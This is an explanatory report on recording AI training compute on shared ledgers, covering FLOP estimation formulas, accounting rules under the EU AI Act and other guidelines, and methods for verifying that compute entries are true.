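# Recording AI training compute on shared ledgers: measuring fair use and penalising hoarding

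## Training compute, shared ledgers and the reasons for joining them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as the addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A shared ledger, such as a blockchain, is an append-only record that several parties keep under common rules so that none of them can alter it alone. Under several proposals, developers would record the compute they use on a shared ledger. The entries would then be used to decide who gets paid, whether a country has kept a treaty, how much compute a laboratory may have next year, or whether someone is hoarding chips that others need.

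Hardly any of this has run at the scale of the leading companies' training runs. The evidence comes from working networks, simulations and plans on paper, and how far to trust a claim depends heavily on which of these supports it.

### Compute, and who has it

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers improve. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, put the largest training runs at close to 10²⁷ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a well-run training job, so one chip would take about 80,000 years to complete such a run, and 100,000 chips would take nine or ten months.

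Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but a chip can be in only one place at a time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) based their case for governing AI through compute on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large clusters of chips are easy to detect, their owners can deny others access, their output is measurable, and a handful of companies control key steps in making the chips. This narrow supply chain also helps keep compute scarce, because production responds slowly even when buyers offer more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projected in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would reach $770 billion in 2026.

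Epoch AI estimates that five of those companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate misses some owners and converts every chip into H100 equivalents by its rated speed, so the second digit of each percentage is unreliable.

But the companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, some 17 times the level of two years before, and OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. A ledger that named only chip owners would therefore attribute some of the best-known models to cloud companies. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, not to research and training. Epoch AI also points out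 that a good deal of AI compute lies outside the top laboratories, although those laboratories' share may become much larger within a few years.

Bornstein and Bedi give the usual reasons for worrying about concentrated compute. Academics and small companies cannot afford to compete, and when they publish a good idea, large companies adopt it and run it at a scale its inventors cannot reach. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2023 went to industry. If more compute keeps producing more capable systems, the few companies with the most compute will also be the first to build any system powerful enough to be dangerous, with little outside check on what they do with it. Access and power are separate concerns, since giving universities a tenth of the world's chips would help their research but leave the other nine tenths as unsupervised as before.

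### What one entry holds

Suppose a university group, Lab A, trains a language model for a week on 512 H100s and enters the fact on a ledger that it keeps together with forty other institutions. The entry might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Lab A's entry | How it could be false although nobody has altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Lab A's digital signature | Lab A also signs as Lab B and Lab C |
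| Which chips | Serial numbers of 512 H100s | Another lab has claimed the same chips |
| How much | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | The chips stood idle for half the week |
| Which model | A fingerprint of the finished weights | Lab A downloaded the model from somebody else |
| When | 2–9 March 2026 | The run took place in January |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one weight among billions gives a completely different string, and with a sound formula it is infeasible to construct a second file that yields the same one. Once it is on the ledger the fingerprint serves as a commitment. Lab A keeps its weights secret, but if it later shows a model to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the string and see whether this is the model of March. (Short, guessable items such as serial numbers need a random value mixed in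 first, or a rival could simply fingerprint every possible serial number and compare.)

The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) records much more detail. It begins with a fingerprint of the full list of training documents and another of the random initial weights. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, it adds the step number, the documents used, the test results and a fingerprint of the new weights. An auditor can then follow the record from the data to the finished model.

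Forty-one institutions can keep one record on a blockchain, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares to a public bulletin board to which people can only add. The institutions exchange messages under a consensus protocol, a set of rules for settling which entries to add and in what order. Each new batch of entries contains the fingerprint of the previous batch, so a change to Lab A's March entry would break every later link, and comparison with the other copies would reveal the change. The system guarantees that everybody sees the same record and that a valid entry is eventually added even if some institutions want to block it, provided that dishonest institutions hold less than a certain share of the voting power, commonly a third or a half.

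The keepers can also store programs, called smart contracts, on the ledger. Once the entries meet a contract's conditions, every keeper runs it automatically and gets the same result. One contract might divide next month's chip-hours among the institutions according to their entries. If an auditor enters a finding of fraud, another might take Lab A's stake, a deposit it paid on joining. A contract can read only what is on the ledger, so outside data, such as a reading from a data centre's power meter, has to come through a relay called an oracle. An oracle can show which source a figure came from, but not whether the source was right.

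A ledger's designers choose who can be a keeper. On an open ledger such as Bitcoin's or Ethereum's, anybody with the equipment or the deposit can join. The system pays keepers in its own currency and, in many designs, confiscates the deposits of those who cheat. Nobody checks identities, so one actor can pose as several, which is called identity splitting or a Sybil attack. On a members-only ledger like Lab A's, the keepers are known organisations that have admitted one another. The ledger needs no currency of its own, the keepers can usually agree faster, and a court or a treaty can bind them. But outsiders have to trust that the members will not collude to rewrite the record.

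The ledger does not measure what the chips do. If Lab A enters 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP but used half of that, all forty-one copies will permanently hold the wrong number. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit when blockchains are used to label content as human-made or AI-made, where the ledger protects a label from being altered but does not make it accurate. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that the checks on its own ledger show that the evidence is intact, but not that anyone carried out the training correctly. Proving that the work took place requires other methods, such as re-running parts of it.

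An honestly recorded entry can also mislead. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with seven organisations involved in running or overseeing shared research computing in Britain. It reports that the records of such systems show how long a job reserved a machine (occupancy), not how much useful computing was done in that time (utilisation). Charging for occupancy rewards users who ask for more than they need. A ledger of reservations would also show reserved but idle chips as busy, so it would miss the hoarding that the scheme is meant to catch.

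### Three reasons to want a record

Open training networks use the record to pay people. Start-ups and researchers in cryptocurrency propose these networks, hoping to train models on computers that strangers contribute over the internet. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, describes the usual roles. Miners supply data, computing or model updates. Validators check what the miners deliver and write the results on the ledger. Delegators lock up money behind miners or validators they believe in and take a share of the rewards.

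*MAGNET* (2026) argues for a ledger on the grounds that people will not lend a machine for months unless they can check for themselves that the network has credited its work. Its reward system has passed unit tests, which check each piece of code separately, but has not yet been tested against cheats on a public network. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) adds a political motive, namely that networks of smaller actors could train capable models on consumer hardware and so avoid the compute bottleneck. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes something similar for inference (running finished models), with a student's graphics card or a school's computer lab earning money in its idle hours.

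Regulators and treaty negotiators would want the record as evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely from the research institute RAND, describes a scheme for states that will limit their own AI only if they can confirm that their rivals are doing the same. Owners and users of large clusters would declare what hardware they have and what they ran on it. A verifier would check that the declarations were accurate and that the work followed the rules, and would look for undeclared work on both known and hidden clusters. A brief from the United Nations (2025) also includes the amount of training compute among the claims that a verification system could cover.

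States and companies will not hand over their models for this purpose, so verification relies largely on fingerprints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting devices to the cables into and out of a data centre to fingerprint all the traffic. The verifier receives the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data and must produce it inside a secure facility when the verifier challenges a particular item. So far the proposal consists of a specification and a cost estimate.

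People in this field disagree about how useful a FLOP total is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threshold on training compute as its working example, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write it into a treaty directly. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft for agreements between rival states, argues that totals are too coarse. A total cannot show that someone used a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, so the draft calls for evidence that identifies every workload. Each position seems right for the kind of rule it addresses, since enforcing a ceiling on the size of training runs requires the total, which is almost no help in enforcing a ban on certain uses.

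Economists and the managers of public computing want the record so that they can divide compute or put a price on it. Bornstein and Bedi propose a scheme borrowed from pollution control, in which a governing body hands out free yearly allowances, efficient companies sell what they do not need, and any company that exceeds its allowance pays a harsh penalty. The scheme covers only the running of models for customers. It excludes training because they fear that a cap would damage research. Their evidence is a proof about one company's choices in a simplified model. Zachariadis and colleagues address a smaller problem, which is who gets to run what, and when, on Britain's shared research machines. They make eight recommendations and would adopt measurement first, because nearly all the others depend on data that nobody yet collects consistently. Both proposals assume a central body that the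 participants accept.

These purposes can conflict, because open networks are meant to spread training over thousands of small owners, while verification is easiest when large training runs happen in a few visible places. Baker and colleagues list large decentralised collections of chips among the things a verifier would have to search for, and the better BlockTrain's approach works, the harder those collections would be to find.

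### Ledger or ordinary database

A database run by one trusted body is cheaper and faster than a shared ledger, but the parties may have no body they all trust. A sole keeper can delete, backdate or refuse entries, or show different versions of the record to different readers. If the United States and China were both recording their training runs, neither would leave those powers with an agency under the other's influence. With a shared ledger, each side holds a full copy and can see any change. A state that has recorded the fingerprint of one training run cannot later substitute a more innocent-looking one. Open networks may also lack a trusted keeper, because the contributors have never met and the company running the database would also owe them money.

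This argument justifies less technology than its advocates sometimes suppose. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency does the multilateral checking, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly. Rivals have sometimes agreed on a record keeper, then, and otherwise have done without one. The working draft on low-trust verification follows the two-party pattern, in which the verifier holds signed fingerprints and the prover keeps the data. This is a kind of shared record, but with only two members and no currency, it is very different from a public blockchain.

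Computing on a blockchain with smart contracts is also expensive. Every validator repeats every computation, so these systems charge fees to limit it, and storing the successive versions of a large model there is infeasible. Allen and colleagues observe that existing projects seem to keep much of their training data and saved models elsewhere, often where users cannot access them. In those cases, readers of the ledger can see hashes of the data and models but cannot inspect the files themselves.

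Confidentiality is the harder problem. A blockchain is public by default, and competitors can learn how many chips Lab A has and when it finished a run even from an entry that contains no weights. Fingerprints hide the contents, but a smart contract cannot do arithmetic on an ordinary fingerprint, so a scheme that scores or taxes compute must either reveal the numbers or use cryptography that needs more computation. Zachariadis and colleagues met reluctance to share data when they asked British operators for job logs. They obtained none on workable terms before their project ended, even though the request was for logs with users' identities disguised and the project was meant to help the operators.

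A shared ledger adds very little where a trusted keeper already exists. Allen and colleagues, many of whom work on blockchains professionally, write that community governance of AI does not inherently require one, and they call governance enforced by blockchain "technically premature". A keeper whom the members mostly trust can also provide much of the protection with little effort, by publishing a fingerprint of the whole database every day for members to save and compare. Members can then detect later tampering, but not a refusal to accept an entry. Designers would do well to ask who would object to a single keeper, and why, before choosing any technology.

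Whichever form the record takes, the scheme must complete the same tasks in the same order. It first needs a counting rule, so that 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP means the same thing when Lab A reports it as when another lab does. It then needs a way to check each entry against what the chips did, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists as an open problem. From the checked count it can calculate a contribution score, which it uses to divide rewards, votes or future compute. The score could be based, for example, on how many accepted models a lab produces per unit of compute. Next, the scheme must distinguish heavy use from compute hoarding, which is holding more compute than one can use productively while others who could use it go without. Shares and penalties come last, so any earlier mistake affects them. If Lab B can pass off idle chips as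 busy ones, it will escape the penalty for hoarding, and a lab that reported honestly may well be penalised instead.

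## Counting the compute that a training run consumes

Lab A's figure of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP is an estimate, like nearly all such figures. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, reports that profilers, which count a job's operations as it runs, sometimes miss operations and sometimes count too many. It also reports that none of the prize-winning papers at three large AI conferences in 2021 stated its compute unambiguously. Developers usually calculate the total instead of profiling it, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long they ran.

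### Two formulas

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter (another name for a weight) so that the prediction improves. In the forward pass each parameter costs about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

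training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. People in the field call this the 6ND formula. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens it gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula leaves out some work, mainly the comparison of each token with the others around it, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Union, checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. The gap would be wider for a model trained mostly on very long texts.

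For mixture-of-experts models, N should include only the parameters that are active for a given token, because each token passes through only a few of the model's subnetworks. If a model has 700 billion parameters and uses 70 billion for each token, entering the larger number overstates the compute tenfold. Parameters that a developer freezes during later training each require about four operations per token instead of six.

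The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the highest rate on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilisation is the fraction of it that the job achieves. Suppose the lab trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 4,096 H100s for 50 days. That is 4.9 million chip-hours, or 1.77 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the usual 16-bit number format, so the cluster could have performed 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. At 36% utilisation, it would have performed 6.3 × 10²⁴, which matches the figure from the model.

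The estimate depends on the utilisation assumed. Erben and colleagues put the normal range for language models at 20% to 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the results of earlier steps. The same 4.9 million chip-hours could therefore amount to anything from 3.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Monitoring software usually displays a different "utilisation", the share of time in which a chip was running anything. That figure can be close to 100% in a job that achieves 36% of peak speed, and anyone who used it in the formula would record nearly three times the true amount.

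### Why the two totals disagree

The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard many of them and calculate them again when needed, which is called recomputation or gradient checkpointing. A lab that recomputes everything makes one extra forward pass, which raises the compute from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

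In the example, the chips would then execute 8.4 × 10²⁴ hardware FLOP, which is the arithmetic they carry out. The 6ND formula would still give 6.3 × 10²⁴ model FLOP, which is the arithmetic that training this model on this data requires. As a share of the same peak, hardware FLOP utilisation would be 48% and model FLOP utilisation 36%.

Crashes widen the gap between declared and executed compute, because the lab has to repeat the steps since it last saved the model. A run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP would execute 1.33 × 10²⁵ FLOP with full activation recomputation, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ if the lab also had to repeat an eighth of the work. Repeating that much would be unusual. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that a chip failure every three hours cut utilisation in the training of Llama 3 by only about 1%.

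The two formulas can also agree because the utilisation figure in one was calculated from the other. Labs usually calculate model FLOP utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6N and dividing by the cluster's peak speed. Putting that percentage into the hardware formula multiplies by the peak speed again and gives back 6ND. An independent check requires utilisation measured by counters on the chips, and the total then includes recomputation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer both formulas and let developers exclude recomputation, but they ask for average "GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind.

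Erben and colleagues compared both estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. They recommend that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product. For 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 8.4 × 10²⁴, the geometric mean is 7.3 × 10²⁴. (Their annex instead specifies the harmonic mean, which gives 7.2 × 10²⁴.) But one figure estimates the arithmetic the model needed and the other estimates the arithmetic the chips did, so the average measures neither. Averaging would make sense if both were noisy estimates of the same quantity.

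A ledger can use both model FLOP and hardware FLOP. Model FLOP allows a fair comparison between a lab that repeats calculations to save memory and one with enough memory to avoid doing so. Hardware FLOP shows how much of the chips' capacity the job used, which matters when others are waiting for them. It is also the figure to compare with a data centre's physical capacity. Baker and colleagues list duplicated operations among the problems to solve in such a comparison.

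Number formats cause another disagreement. Computers can store a decimal number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do each second. In an 8-bit format, the peak for the same cluster over the same 50 days would be 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a lab that trained in 8 bits but used the 16-bit peak would halve its recorded total. Many jobs mix formats. When these can't be separated, Erben and colleagues would use the peak speed of the smallest format, accepting that this may overstate the total.

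The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of counting guidelines from an association of large AI developers, both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the number of operations mainly drives capability. Erben and colleagues agree that, for the same FLOP, a model trained in 32 bits does only marginally better than one trained in 16. The rule works less well for sharing out chips, because a lab that moves from 16 to 8 bits may record twice the FLOP for the same chip-hours and so appear to have used twice as much of the shared hardware. Recording chip-hours beside FLOP would show that its use of the chips had not changed.

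The choice of unit can also cause errors. Some programmers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the total. Some low-precision formats use integers, so a strict count of floating-point operations would record zero for a run in such a format. The Frontier Model Forum avoids this by counting integer operations as well. For BitNet, an experimental design with one-bit weights, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16. They get this figure by dividing 6 by an energy saving, so it describes electricity use, and the number of operations may fall much less.

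### What belongs in the total

When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, it hardly mattered which activities a count of training compute included. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, made up 90–99% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers have since shifted more of their compute outside pre-training. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on later stages.

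The table below describes a hypothetical project built around the 70-billion-parameter model. The lab already owns a 400-billion-parameter model, which it uses as a teacher to generate a trillion tokens of training text. The last three columns apply the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines, the European Commission's guidelines, and a broader approach from *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025).

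| Work | FLOP (× 10²⁴) | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training text | 0.8 | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts |
| Recomputation | 2.1 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Discarded versions and experiments | 2.0 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
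| Training the teacher | 36 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| **Total** | **48.8** | **7.9** | **8.7** | **48.8** |

A lab could honestly report either 7.9 × 10²⁴ or 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same model, and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP lies between the two figures.

**Failed runs and experiments.** The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions because nothing from them goes explicitly into the final model. The European Commission likewise exempts work that helped only by teaching the researchers something. Erben and colleagues compare such experiments to earlier published research, which also improves a model but isn't counted in its compute. That reasoning suits a count meant to indicate what a model can do, but not a ledger meant to show who is using the chips, because failed experiments use chips just as successful ones do.

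**Synthetic data.** Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. Generating a trillion tokens with the 400-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the lab keeps only the best tenth, the European Commission still counts all of this compute, on the grounds that the lab had to generate the rejects to find the good ones. Counting only the tenth would give 8 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text, so a lab could cut its count by publishing the data. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, partly so that labs that generate data and labs that buy it face the same rule, but they concede that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

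In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", which can take far less compute than training the teacher did. Casper and colleagues use the term "distillation loophole" for the gap in compute accounts when the teacher's training is left out. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the training of R1, the stronger model from which DeepSeek partly distilled it. They say an early draft of the European Commission's guidelines counted the teacher's training. The final version exempts that training but still counts the forward passes that produce private data.

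If five students learn from one teacher and each student's entry includes the teacher's 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the ledger will count that training run six times, once for the teacher and once for each student. This isn't a problem for a regulator looking at one model at a time, but it would make the ledger's total higher than the compute the chips performed. It would be better to record the teacher's run once and link each student's entry to it.

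**Reinforcement learning.** In this stage, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The 6ND formula counts the training updates but not the compute used to produce the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate the search behind each move at 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and the training on that move at 10¹¹, so counting only the updates would have captured less than 0.2% of the compute. They propose counting any computation that either changes the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The second condition covers self-play. The European Commission excludes the training of separate reward models, which score the attempts.

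Compute is a poor guide to the value of these later stages. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model built on Llama, Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of preference training (teaching the model which of two answers people would like better) took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The original training took about 80,000 times as much, yet the preference training still raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

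Suppose Lab B downloads another developer's finished 70-billion-parameter open model and trains it on another 100 billion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. If the ledger includes the original training, Lab B's entry becomes 150 times larger. Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute behind open resources that a developer obtained free, with one exception. A lab might publish its own half-finished model and then treat it as a free resource to avoid counting the earlier training, so regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months.

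The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU guidance, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Lab B, that would mean more than 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about five trillion tokens. If Lab B cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model in the highest-risk class and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

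Suppose a lab combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The European Commission would add up their training compute and count 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the largest model, 10²⁵ FLOP, because the combined model may be little more capable than its parts. They admit that a developer could hide compute under this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

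### Seven principles and the narrower rules

Casper and colleagues wrote their principles for regulators who attach duties to a model's cost or compute. In short, they recommend that regulators:

1. count all the money and compute that a developer spends on the way to the final system;
2. exclude what lies behind existing, openly available resources;
3. exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, if it does not also make the model more capable;
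4. accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach;
5. require an itemised report that an auditor can check;
6. set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which triggers the duties;
7. update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

The proposal's main argument is that developers will shape a project around whatever the rules leave out. This is also why it sets separate thresholds for compute and cost. Machine-written training data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, whereas human-written data is expensive and takes none, so if the law measured only one, a developer could choose a mixture that keeps that number low. The proposal also treats formal partners as a single developer, to stop companies from dividing one project among several legal entities.

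The Frontier Model Forum wants a number that represents a model's capability, so its exclusions make sense. Recomputation, for example, saves memory but doesn't make the model more capable. If it counted, a lab with less memory per chip would appear to have built a more powerful model. The Forum also accepts any set of approximations that changes the total by less than 5%, and asks for a report on only the best variant of each base model every six months, since testing every variant would be very expensive. A narrow count takes less work to produce and reveals less of a developer's research. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their own approach takes more work and reveals more, and they have no clear way to count basic research that is later used for several models.

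The narrow count is still open to the abuse that Erben and colleagues describe, most clearly in distillation, where leaving out the teacher can remove most of the compute behind a model. The broad approach is a better starting point for a ledger that shares out chips, because recomputation and failed runs occupy machines that others could have used. The exemption for safety work fits less well, since it would make busy chips look idle. Erben and colleagues also warn that safety is often hard to separate from capability, and that safety techniques can themselves make a model more capable. A ledger could record safety work under its own label, and the rules on shares and penalties could then treat it more leniently.

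### Thresholds in law

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed that threshold but not count as general-purpose, because it does only one thing.

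The provider must give notice within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold or learning that it will cross it, which can be before training starts. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the timetable in its General FAQ, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, and providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

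Estimates must be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If two labs each execute exactly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one could report 4.9 × 10²⁴ and the other 9.0 × 10²⁴, and both would be within the margin. This difference matters little for a threshold meant to sort models by order of magnitude, but a ledger that paid or charged labs in proportion to their reported FLOP would pay or charge one lab nearly twice as much as the other for identical work.

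Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recount in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and that President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold that combined 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of over $100 million, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Both texts counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Pistillo and colleagues regard a compute threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer examination, which is a much less demanding task than setting anyone's share of compute.

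### A standard entry

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has called on three standards bodies (NIST, ISO and IEEE) to work with the companies that already track compute internally on a common way of recording it. CSET compares this to financial accounting, where shared principles allow a company to combine its accounts from several banks and investors to compare it with other companies. Compute has no equivalent principles. Erben and colleagues also found no standard method that works across different kinds of model and training, and Casper and colleagues leave the drafting of concrete standards to future work.

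A ledger's members would therefore have to write their own. The European Commission's notice, with one estimate and a description, is too thin for the purpose, because nobody could recalculate the total under a different rule. Adding the itemised report of Casper and colleagues, the technical records that Erben and colleagues want developers to keep, and the number format that *Please Report Your Compute* asks for would give something like this:

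| Field | Entry for the 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Job | Main pre-training run (each later stage, experiment and failed run has its own line) |
| Chips and time | 4,096 H100s for 50 days; 4.9 million chip-hours |
| Number format and peak speed | 16-bit; 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second |
| Model and data | 70 billion active parameters; 15 trillion tokens |
| Model FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴, by the 6ND formula |
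| Hardware FLOP | 8.4 × 10²⁴, from chip counters showing 48% utilisation |
| Inherited work | Links to the entries for the teacher and any base model |
| Estimates and exemptions | What the lab estimated or left out, and its reasons |
| Rules | Version of the counting rules; margin of error |

Recording each item on its own line matters more than choosing a single correct total. A regulator can then add up the items that the AI Act counts, a chip-sharing scheme can add up the hardware FLOP, and its members can recalculate old totals when they change the rules. However, the lab has to separate the lines during the work. Chip counters cannot show which of two techniques running on the same chip used the operations, so Erben and colleagues advise against rules that exclude particular techniques.

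They also propose using averages instead of a log for every chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, so a complete record would be unmanageable. The average number of working chips, their utilisation and the total running time would be enough for the calculation.

The table includes the sizes of the model and its training data, which developers guard more closely than their hardware figures. The lab could enter a commitment to those two numbers and show them only to an auditor, but other members could then no longer check the 6ND calculation for themselves.

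Labs also need a rule for when to report compute, because they can forecast a run's total before it begins but know the actual figure only afterwards. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify regulators when they commit the chips, when training ends and when the model is final. On an append-only ledger, each notification would be a new entry linked to the previous one, so the forecast would stay visible beside the result.

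## Checking that a ledger entry is true

A lab gains by claiming FLOP it never performed if the scheme pays for compute, and by leaving out FLOP it did perform if a law or treaty sets a ceiling. Most checking methods are much better at catching inflated claims than omissions, and the stronger methods tend to cost more.

### Logs of fingerprints

The weakest evidence is a log that the lab keeps while it trains. The "Proof of Training Ledger" in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, which records the data, test results and a fingerprint of the weights as training proceeds, links its entries in a chain:

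hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

Here H is the hash formula and hₜ is the fingerprint after step t. As in a blockchain, altering an early entry changes every later fingerprint, including the last one, which other people already hold. The program builds a Merkle tree from the training documents by fingerprinting each document, then each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one, the root, remains. The lab publishes only the root, and can later prove that a given document was among a million others by revealing about twenty fingerprints.

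An auditor recomputes the root, replays the chain, compares the first and last weights with their commitments, and checks that the recorded results agree with the entries. A lab that never trained anything can pass all four checks by downloading a finished model, inventing a series of weights leading up to it, and fingerprinting them in order. The paper acknowledges this limit. Its prototype trained a simple classifier on a dozen examples per subject, so the overhead of logging a large run is unknown.

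The log is still worth keeping because it commits the lab to one account of the run before anyone asks about it. If an auditor later picks step 40,217 to check, the lab cannot tailor its record of that step to the audit.

### Testing the finished model

Another check that takes little compute is to test the trained model rather than the training process. Li and Dahmani (2023) describe a version called proof of training in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* A client posts an initial model and training data, and competing miners train the model and commit to their results. The client releases the test data only after they commit, so nobody can train on it. Validators then score the models with a formula that gives everyone the same result. During a challenge period, anyone can dispute a score, and a successful challenger earns a reward. Scoring a model, and therefore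 settling a dispute, should take far less compute than training.

A high score shows that a model works, but it is little guide to how much compute went into it. One miner may have downloaded a good model and adjusted it slightly, while another used ten times as much compute on failed attempts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, repeat a further objection, that nobody can tell in advance how much work a given accuracy will take, or whether it is possible at all. A scheme that pays for results can work despite these problems, but a compute ledger needs evidence about the training itself.

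### Re-running sampled steps

An auditor who has the starting weights, the data and the settings can repeat part of the training and check whether the result matches what the lab reported. Jia and colleagues developed this idea as proof-of-learning. The trainer saved its weights at regular intervals, and the verifier re-ran the intervals in which the weights had changed most, expecting a forged record to contain suspicious jumps. Because repeated training rarely gives identical numbers, the verifier accepted small differences. Zhao and colleagues recount that other researchers then broke the scheme. A forger who knew which intervals the verifier would choose, and how much error it would tolerate, could build a false record that passed the check.

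Choosing the intervals at random removes the first of these weaknesses. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, divide a run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment the lab saves the weights at the start and the end, along with the order of the data, and after each full pass through the data it puts a Merkle root of these records on a ledger. The verifier draws segments with a random number that did not exist when the lab made its commitment, such as the fingerprint of the ledger's next block. If the lab fabricated a share s of the run, each draw misses the fabricated part with probability 1 − s. For k draws,

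chance that the false run passes ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

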